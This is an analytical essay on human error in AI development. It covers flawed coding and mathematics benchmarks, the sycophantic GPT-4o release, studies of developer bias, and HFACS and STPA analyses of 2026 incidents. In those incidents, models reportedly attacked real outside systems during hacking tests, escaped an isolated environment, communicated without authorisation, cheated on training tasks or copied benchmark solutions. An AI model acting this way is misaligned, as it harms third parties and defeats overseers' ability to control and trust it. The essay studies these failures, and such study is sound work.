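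The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a detail of the original programmers' fix. In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a model would fail if it fixed the bug correctly but named its function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmers fixed at the same time.

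In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem when OpenAI cut 1,699 candidates to 500. If all 1,199 rejected candidates were faulty, and the problems outside the later audit are sound, the reviewers caught 1,199 of 1,281 faulty problems and missed 82, or 6.4%. That would be a respectable rate for such difficult checking, but about one in six of the 500 remaining problems was still faulty because so many of the original candidates were.

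The other 362 problems may well have the opposite flaw, tests that accept wrong repairs. OpenAI examined problems that a model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. Models will usually pass the problems whose tests are too lenient.

OpenAI found that problems from the test had leaked into the models' training, which had raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on the software's published release notes to work out a requirement missing from the problem description. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some problems. OpenAI gives examples of leaked problems but no count. It stopped reporting scores on this benchmark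 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and they identified 249 as broken.

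The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that top score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

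OpenAI has a stake in this, since tests that reject good answers lower its models' scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15–24%. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tests that are too lenient, so the two may not disagree much. The author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

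FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

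| Benchmark | Who audited it | Problems examined closely | Found faulty | Share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, its curator | 138 that o3 often failed | About 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, which had recommended it | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% of public tasks |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, its maintainer | Full set, first with AI | 147 | 42% |

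These percentages can't be used to rank the three benchmarks by quality, because the audits searched in different ways and counted different faults. Epoch AI's 42% includes every problem it changed or dropped, whether or not the error was fatal. FrontierMath's high rate is understandable, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so very few people can check an answer. Adding a second reviewer, the usual remedy, is expensive, and until recently no model could do the review.

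### Why the agreeable GPT-4o passed review

OpenAI's reviewers had four kinds of evidence about the GPT-4o update. They ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and safety tests that focused on the harm a malicious user could do. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which was known internally as a "vibe check". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

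OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, mainly because users had responded well, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

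The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so an error that lasts a weekend can reach many of them.

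The A/B test had little chance of revealing the model's flattery. One of its measures was the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on a signal from the same buttons, so flattery that earned a thumbs-up in training would also earn one in the test. Swain and Guttmann would have recognised this dependence between training and test. Adding more users to the test would not have reduced it.

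None of the automated tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the review. In Reason's terms, this gap in testing was a latent condition and the decision to launch was the active failure. The review's rules made that decision more likely because certain safety results were grounds for stopping a launch, but a bad personality was not.

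The people who overruled the testers may deserve less blame than it seems. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and it does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. If they had felt uneasy every time, the company had overruled them before without problems. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and no outsider has published the test results. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent the testers' doubts, since they make its decision look worse.

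### Favourable results and first guesses

Several of these errors produced welcome results. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it more weight. A developer who expects a new model to be better will look for faults in the test after a bad score but accept a good score without checking the test.

A researcher who looks for errors only when a score disappoints her can inflate her results without being dishonest. Suppose set-up errors raise the score by five points in one experiment out of ten and lower it by five points in another. If she corrects all the errors, or none, her scores are right on average. If she investigates only the disappointing scores, she removes the errors that lowered her scores and keeps those that raised them, so her average score is half a point too high, which can be enough to claim first place.

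Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point, even an arbitrary one. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) presents confirmation bias as one result of anchoring, because people who start from an opinion gather evidence around it and adjust too little. The paper traces such biases through the stages of building a model. For example, developers tend to use whatever data are easy to get and to assume that the people in them are typical. Vakali and Tantalaki describe a smile detector trained on few Asian faces. If the test pictures have the same gap, the detector scores well and nobody discovers that it fails on Asian faces.

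This is a plausible account of where biases could enter, but it contains no measurements of how often they do. The GPT-4o decision shows why a bias is hard to establish afterwards. The staff may have trusted the A/B test because they wanted to launch, or because they reasoned that thousands of ratings outweigh a few vague impressions, which is usually sensible. Either reason would have led to the same decision. Trust in a favourable metric is a bias only if people would have doubted the same metric had it been unfavourable, and OpenAI has not said what it would have done if the A/B result had been bad and the testers had been happy.

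### Fourteen programmers under observation

Researchers can study these biases more directly by watching people work. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, observed seven student and seven professional programmers who used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, to help write code. Each programmer worked for an hour over a video call on a project they chose, thinking aloud, and then answered questions for 15–20 minutes. They were mostly building ordinary software, so they were users of AI as much as developers, but people who build AI models increasingly work the same way.

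The researchers first compiled a list of 239 biases by combining 37 from earlier software research with Wikipedia's list. They removed duplicates, one bias with contradictory definitions, and 77 that seemed irrelevant, such as seeing faces in random patterns. Together with a cognitive psychologist, they then removed 63 more that they judged to be fallacies or mental shortcuts. They sorted the remaining 90 into 15 categories. Two researchers labeled each step a programmer took and discussed their differences until they agreed.

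The paper links 983 of 2,013 actions (48.8%) to at least one bias. The share was 56.4% among the 808 actions that involved an LLM and 43.7% among the rest. The abstract mistakenly gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved an LLM, which was 46.4%.

The table lists the categories in order of frequency. An action could fall into several categories. "Reversed" means that the programmer later undid, redid or discarded the action.

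| Category | What the programmer does | LLM actions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Takes the quick result despite later costs | 156 | 46 |
| Suggester preference | Trusts the machine's suggestion without evidence | 102 | 22 |
| Familiarity preference | Sticks to known tools | 89 | 25 |
| Memory bias | Relies on whatever comes to mind most easily | 80 | 26 |
| Belief confirmation | Favours what fits a prior belief | 77 | 26 |
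| Fixation | Holds on to an initial assumption | 76 | 33 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Expects too much or too little | 41 | 15 |
| Self-preference | Overrates their own work or judgement | 31 | 12 |
| Humanisation | Treats the tool as a person | 14 | 3 |
| Risk avoidance | Puts certainty before the best outcome | 12 | 2 |
| Narrative preference | Attends to one side of a matter | Under 10 | – |
| Generalisation | Judges all cases by one | Under 10 | – |
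| Comparison | Misjudges an option because of what it stands beside | Under 10 | – |
| Resort to default | Keeps the default option | None seen | – |
| Conspiracy | Sees meaning in coincidence | None seen | – |

Fixation led to reversal most often, in 43% of cases. One programmer pasted in code from ChatGPT to read a file and got an error. She blamed the environment and kept running copies of the same code before she noticed that the file path was wrong. In a case of belief confirmation, ChatGPT gave a programmer a faulty answer and later the correct one, which he dismissed as the same thing again. The clearest case of suggester preference, which includes automation bias, was a man who did not want to deal with the web language HTML. He pasted in complete programs, without reading them, until one ran.

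The headline figure of 48.8% should be interpreted with caution, because a biased action is not necessarily an error. Saying "thank you" to a chatbot, for example, counted as humanisation. The researchers also had to infer bias from what people said and did. Their significance tests treat the 2,013 actions as independent although they came from only 14 people, so one careless programmer could account for much of a difference. Using the same ten categories as an earlier study of programmers without LLMs, Zhou and colleagues found that 47.1% of actions were biased, hardly more than the 45.7% in that study.

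Bias also did little to predict wasted work. The programmers reversed 29.8% of their biased LLM actions and, by subtraction, about 29% of the unbiased ones. The bias labels may capture little that matters. Reversal may also be a poor measure, because programmers don't reverse bad code if they never notice it, and an hour of observation would miss those errors.

To find countermeasures, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 22 other developers, who read short scenarios and suggested what might help. The study did not test their suggestions. The developers recommended clarifying the requirements, writing the tests and trying the problem alone before using an LLM. When prompting, they would give precise context and make the model explain its suggestions. They advised reading the code line by line, building in small pieces, comparing several solutions and asking a colleague to review the work. Afterwards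 they would rerun old tests and keep a version they could return to. Some also wanted the tools to change, for example by offering alternatives, warning of likely errors or asking a question when someone kept returning with the same problem.

### Feeling faster

Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them overall. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had known for years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

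*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, reports a trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, that means they thought they had needed 80 minutes when they had needed 119. Using AI barely changed their estimate, which looks like anchoring, though the trial was not designed to identify a bias. Waiting for a model may also feel easier than typing. Outside experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of nearly 40%.

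The slowdown was uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%, and it applied to people who knew their code extremely well and used tools that are now old. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time, and newly recruited ones an estimated 4% less. The plausible ranges for both estimates included no effect.

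METR did not trust these estimates because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding up work more than it had estimated, but could not say how much more.

The later findings make it doubtful that AI still slows such programmers down, but they do not show that programmers have become better at judging their own speed. If an AI company asks its engineers how much faster they work with AI, it can't tell from the answers whether they are off by 20 percentage points or 40.

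### Can incident reports show developers' errors?

Read and colleagues found that researchers know much less about designers' errors than about those of frontline workers. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to close part of that gap using the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from the news. They started with 1,256 entries and used an LLM to pick out 286 incidents that happened at work. They had survey data on the tasks involved in 214 of these.

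In the survey, 202 workers and 197 developers had rated what an AI system should be like for particular tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as fast or explainable, and imaginative or practical. The researchers then used the LLM to judge, from news reports of each incident, whether the system had shown a trait that workers did not want and whether the incident would have happened without that trait. By this standard, a mismatch with workers' wishes contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%. The researchers call this "misalignment", but they do not mean that a system knowingly acted against its developer's intent.

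They then asked how many mismatches came from design choices. One incident can involve several tasks, and they counted 378 cases in which a task had a mismatch. They attributed 293 of these to developers. The paper reports this as 73.6%, although 293 of 378 is 77.5%. Both figures are shares of tasks, so they don't mean that developers caused three-quarters of the incidents.

One example is Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers. It dismissed drivers largely on measures of punctuality, with little human review, and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. Human resources staff had said in the survey that they wanted explainable systems for such work, while developers had put more value on speed. The harm to drivers is consistent with this mismatch, and with a remark by an Amazon engineer, quoted in the press, that the programme's benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage".

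Most cases lack such a quotation. The 197 developers in the survey had not built the systems that failed, so their preferences can only suggest what the actual designers wanted. In another incident, a South African legal team used an AI research tool that invented case law, and the researchers classed the tool as too imaginative. A developer who prefers an imaginative assistant is not asking for fictitious judgments, and this tool's developers may have tried hard to prevent them.

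The method also makes mismatches easy to find. The most common one, in 58.8% of cases, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it "precise". Almost any system that makes an error is imprecise, and almost any such incident would have gone better with a precise one. A case was attributed to the developers if they differed from the workers on even one trait. If the two groups had only a 10% chance of differing on each of the twelve pairs of traits, and the differences were unrelated, they would still differ on at least one pair in 72% of tasks (1 − 0.9¹²), so a result of 74% or 77% is weaker evidence than it seems.

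Checking the LLM's work carefully does not solve this. On samples of 100 incidents, its classifications agreed closely with those of two researchers, so it probably applied the rules as they intended. But the rules themselves may not identify causes, and De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their method cannot determine whether they do.

Press reports tend to cover newsworthy harm, much of it in the United States, and seldom describe how a design team reached its decisions. They also leave out systems that had the same mismatch but harmed nobody, so, like a nuclear plant's error reports, they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The database can still help developers find design choices worth questioning, such as a dismissal system that gives no reasons. It is less useful for finding subtle failures such as excessive politeness, which accounted for only 0.4% of the mismatched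 cases. The researchers warn that such failures take time to surface and may never make the news.

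## Can methods made for operators explain errors in AI development?

An AI company that investigates its own failures knows much more about them than the press does, and methods from other industries could help it interpret what it finds. Methods that calculate the chance of an error, such as THERP and HEART, are hard to use on AI development. Methods that sort errors by their causes are easier to use, although they don't show how likely an error is.

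### From the control room to the laboratory

A reactor crew works from written procedures and rehearses them in a simulator, so an analyst can list the steps and estimate how often people miss one. People who test AI models have few procedures that stay the same for long. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began testing its Claude models for hacking skills in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has added new sets as the models improved. Irregular, which builds such tests for several AI companies, runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, often with different settings. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the typical turnaround as 48 to 72 hours. HEART has a generic task for unfamiliar work done at speed, but its nominal error probability is 0.55, so a manager learns only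 that an error is more likely than not.

AI developers also get feedback later than operators do. An operator who opens the wrong valve will often see a gauge move within minutes, but if a tester mistakenly leaves a machine connected to the internet, the test may run normally and produce a believable score. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems during a test, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Whoever set up that test could have repeated the error for seven months without learning from it.

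The biggest obstacle is that a human error probability requires a count of the opportunities for error, and AI companies publish a different number. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That figure counts runs, but nobody makes a new decision for each run. Suppose an engineer sets up ten test environments, mistakenly leaves one online, and launches 1,000 runs in each. In one run, the model gets out of the test environment and causes harm. The rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, but the engineer got one set-up in ten wrong. With 100 environments of 100 runs each and one left online, the same rate of harm would correspond to one bad set-up in 100. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic has said how many set-ups there were.

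People who label pictures or check test problems do much the same thing thousands of times, and auditors have counted their errors in ImageNet and SWE-bench, so calculating error rates could work for these jobs. For a decision that a team makes once, an investigator can still ask what led to the error, and a single well-documented case is enough to begin.

### Four levels of causes

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for accidents in US naval aviation. They turned Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions into a list of categories on four levels. The investigator starts at the bottom, with the accident, and works upwards.

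Unsafe acts are the errors and violations of the people closest to the accident. In the invented case of the engineer and the test machine, these are the skipped step and the second engineer's signature. The next level, preconditions, covers circumstances that made the acts more likely, such as fatigue, poor communication or a phone call at the wrong moment. Supervision covers what the managers directly above did or allowed. If the team lead knew that people had been signing for months without looking, that belongs here. The top level covers the organisation's budgets, schedules, culture and standard ways of working, such as reusing a template made for another purpose.

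The US armed services apply a detailed version of the system to their own accidents. The Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* includes version 8.0, from 2022. Investigators establish what happened and map the causes and effects, including which failures contributed to others, before they choose any codes. They then write a statement of evidence for each code, and if they struggle to write one, the code probably doesn't belong. Near misses get the same treatment as serious accidents because the same latent failures are often behind both.

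An unsafe act in this version is either an error or a "known deviation", which is roughly what Reason called a violation. Code AE102 covers failing to follow a procedure or checklist correctly, so it fits the engineer's skipped step. If his laboratory had no checklist, the code would not apply, and the investigator would have to look for the cause at a higher level, in the lack of a written standard. AI laboratories have few settled procedures, so investigators there can expect to do this often.

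Two investigators may still sort the same facts differently. In 2010 Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock published a test of an Australian military version of HFACS on air traffic control incidents. Coders had low agreement with one another, even on the broad categories, and were inconsistent with their own earlier codes when they repeated the exercise months later. A company could therefore use HFACS to check that it has looked at all four levels, but it should be wary of counting codes to claim that, say, 40% of its failures were supervisory.

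### A wrong picture of the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands to something else and gets feedback from it. It chooses commands based on its picture of the thing it controls. If that picture is wrong, a command that seems sensible can be dangerous, as happened at Three Mile Island.

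The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, such as damage to an outside company, and which states of the system could lead to them. Next comes a diagram that shows who controls what, with an arrow for every command and every piece of feedback. The analyst then takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the engineer's overnight test, they might be:

- **A needed command is missing.** Nobody stops the test when the model leaves its mock targets.
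- **Someone gives an unsafe command.** The engineer starts the test while the machine is online.
- **The timing or order is wrong.** He starts it before his colleague has inspected the settings.
- **The command lasts too long or ends too soon.** The test runs on all night with nobody present.

The last step is to ask what could lead someone to act this way. The engineer might start the test because he remembers working through the checklist and nothing on his screen shows that the machine is online. An analyst who wrote this down beforehand would probably ask for a display that shows whether the machine is connected. A controller can also understand the situation correctly but follow a bad rule for acting on it. The second engineer knows he has not looked at the settings and signs anyway, so a better display would not change what he does.

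STPA needs no record of past accidents, so it suits new technology, but its results depend heavily on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the team that wrote the template, the analysis won't reveal that the template was made for other work. The method also doesn't rank the scenarios it produces, so managers who receive a hundred of them must use judgement to decide which to deal with first.

### Adaptations for software and AI

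These methods have the longest record in ordinary software development. Gursimran Walia and Jeffrey Carver asked students to inspect requirements documents, which describe what a program should do, and to trace each fault they found back to the human error behind it. The students then inspected the document again with those errors in mind. In four related studies published in 2013, this helped them find faults they had missed. Looking for the underlying misunderstanding makes sense because one that produced a fault has often produced others. Vaibhav Anu, Carver and others later sorted the errors people make in writing requirements into slips, lapses and mistakes. The tests involved students and ordinary programs, though, and a requirements document is easier to inspect than a training set of millions of examples.

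Glenn Carter and three co-authors proposed a "data hazard analysis" for training data in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems*, a 2023 issue of the *Journal of System Safety*. They suggest examining the attributes of a data set qualitatively, to reduce the risk that bad data will produce a bad model. In the same issue, Dustin Birch and two colleagues present a new method for calculating human error probabilities in manufacturing, remote operation and driving. The contrast fits the argument about counting, since factory workers and drivers repeat their actions and the designers of a data set mostly don't. Data hazard analysis is still a proposal, but an analysis of this sort might have prompted the makers of the smile detector to ask which faces were missing.

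In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to the most capable AI models. He started with a published safety argument about a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets, then derived a list of unsafe commands and explored how some of them could arise. He concluded that the method can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This trial on paper shows that STPA can be applied to such a system, but nobody has compared laboratories that use it with laboratories that don't.

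*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) adds a search for cognitive biases to two older methods, the Swiss cheese model and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree. The latter is a structured set of questions about an organisation's controls. The analyst looks for biases at every level, including among managers and regulators. One such bias is "techno-solutionism", in which people leave the social setting out of a technical problem.

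Appicharla applied the combination to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving system struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had ruled out emergency braking in such a situation and relied on the test driver to step in, but the driver was looking at her phone. The official investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of test drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency.

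The official report had thus already covered several levels of the organisation, and it is hard to say what identifying biases adds. Calling a manager's decision biased requires some knowledge of what the manager knew and considered at the time. Appicharla, who worked from public documents, warns of gaps in accident reports and of hindsight bias. The method has therefore been applied in one desk study, which demonstrates it more than tests it.

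Schemes for classifying AI incidents face a similar shortage of facts. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor (2022) devised one for the AI Incident Database in which experts label what a system was for, what technology it used and which technical failure caused the harm. They accept that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, so the experts often have to infer them. The scheme is also designed to record technical causes, such as a model failing on unfamiliar data, and not causes such as a team skipping a check because it was behind schedule.

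### The tests that were online

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies that it said neither had known about. It had begun its review a week earlier, after OpenAI reported an incident of its own. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

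This review missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and it overlooked some. If the staff assumed the agent had found everything, they made what automation research calls an omission error, but Anthropic does not say how they checked its work. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in all.

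The table sorts the known facts into the levels of HFACS. Most come from the two companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic about several of the unknowns in a letter of 2 September because its earlier reply had not answered those questions.

| Level | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
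| Unsafe acts | Someone left the machines online. Someone gave a fictional target a name that matched a real website. Anthropic's prompts wrongly ruled out internet access. | Who did these things and when. Whether leaving the machines online was a slip, a lapse or a mistake. |
| Preconditions | The companies misunderstood each other about the set-up. Logs full of mock attacks made a real attack hard to spot. | How busy, tired or experienced the staff were. |
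| Supervision | Nobody checked every route to the internet before the runs. Nobody watched these logs in real time. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. | Whether the companies kept network logs and who had to read them. Whether anyone noticed odd traffic before 23 July. |
| Organisation | Anthropic relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. Its security drive in the spring overlooked outside partners' tests. Irregular usually worked to deadlines of two or three days. | Whether anyone had warned of the danger. Whether the deadlines contributed. |

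Read and colleagues complain that investigators often stop at the individual, but here the published record contains a fair amount about the organisations and almost nothing about what any individual did. Anthropic says it follows a blameless approach, which protects staff and probably makes them more candid. But an outsider can't tell whether someone forgot to close the connection, which calls for better design, or believed it should be open, which calls for clearer instructions.

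The levels are also less distinct than they appear in the table. The misunderstanding was a precondition if two employees misheard each other, but an organisational failure if the companies had no procedure for agreeing on a set-up. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions, which suggests it was an organisational failure.

The matching name is even harder to classify. Irregular usually checks that an invented company does not share its name with a real one, and it attributes the failure to "human oversight". It also says the real website was little known, and that new websites can appear after a test has been designed. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that these are three different explanations and Irregular doesn't say which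 one applies. A careless check would be an unsafe act. If no reasonable check could have found the website, there was no error. If the website was newer than the test, the failure was not repeating the check, which is a matter for supervision or the organisation.

Irregular's error was also a latent condition for other companies. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website while in Irregular's environment, after the same kind of confusion over a name. Meta also disclosed a breach during an Irregular test. In a database, these would look like separate failures at three companies, but the companies shared a supplier and perhaps a single bad set-up. The number of errors is disputed. Irregular traces the disclosures to one test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

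### Was it simply human error?

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment. People had given the models a false picture of their situation. In STPA's terms, the models were controllers acting sensibly on bad information, and the remedy was to correct it and close the connection.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when it had inferred those beliefs from their written reasoning. That inference was also a human error in reading a model's output. Its researchers had since re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the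 evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief about its surroundings can't fully explain this behaviour, and Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, behaved differently. It identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The same human error had put both models online, but better instructions would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

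One way to test the claim that the incident was "simply human error" is to keep the set-up the same and change the model. Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation reflects the real world, but if those figures held there, replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would have prevented about five-eighths of the harmful runs. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them. The two shares add up to more than 100% because either change can prevent the same run, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the incident was human error.

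A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, supports the same conclusion. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, but had not told them how they could and could not use it. Mythos 5 used the access to attack a real software project. As Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, and three other models did so in 0–13% of theirs. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the researchers started from a transcript in which it had already gone wrong, but the gap is large.

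OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which prompted Anthropic's review, fits the phrase "human error" least well. OpenAI's models found their own way out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. An investigator who looked only for an engineer's mistake would miss most of what happened.

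People still had chances to prevent the breach. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's own report that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI concedes in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An investigator using HFACS would look at supervision and communication between teams. It is less clear whether the team made an error, because that depends on how strange the signals looked in May and how many similar ones had turned out to be harmless.

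The phrase "human error" could also cover training, since people trained the models. Anthropic has found that flawed training tasks, such as ones a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. Its automated monitors had flagged some of these tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects the flawed tasks are partly linked to the incidents, but it has found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Even if it finds one, calling the whole chain "human error" would not help anyone decide whether to change the network, the prompt, the training tasks or the review of warnings.

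HFACS has no level for what the model did. The military version separates human failures from failures of "materiel", meaning equipment, so a model whose reasoning led it to continue an attack would have to be classed with mechanical faults. STPA can treat the model as another controller, with its own representation of the situation and way of choosing actions. The analyst can then ask the same questions about the model as about the engineer who started the test.

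## Why do users misread what a model tells them?

The doctor on the night shift may have taken the word "pneumonia" to mean that the software had taken into account everything in the notes, including the swollen calf. Nothing on the screen indicated that it had. If so, in STPA's terms, her mental model of the system was wrong before she made any decision about the patient.

Misreading of this kind is an error of interpretation, which Reason would class as a mistake. The user forms a false belief about how likely an output is to be right, or about what it is based on. Relying on the output is a separate step, which can go wrong even when the user has interpreted the output correctly. Suppose two lawyers each use a wrong answer of a kind that is right 60% of the time. One was almost certain the answer was right, so she misread it. The other judged the odds correctly but had a hearing in ten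 minutes and took the risk. Knowing how reliable such answers are would have helped only the first lawyer, but a count of people who accepted wrong advice would include both.

### Long answers and confident wording

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in an output and how often such outputs are correct. Suppose a user gets 20 answers from a chatbot. She is 90% sure of each of ten answers, and seven are right. She is 60% sure of each of the other ten, and five are right. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 10 in the second, so her average calibration error is 15 points.

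She can still tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, since the answers she trusted more were right more often. Researchers call this ability discrimination. Another user who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, because 12 of the 20 were right, but his estimates would not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, which developers can often read but users rarely see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the model's written explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models'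 usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The models' own probabilities were a much better guide than users' confidence to whether an answer was right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the model gave the right one a higher probability 75–78% of the time. Users were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the exam questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy. Their average calibration error with GPT-3.5 was about 29 points, and users who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

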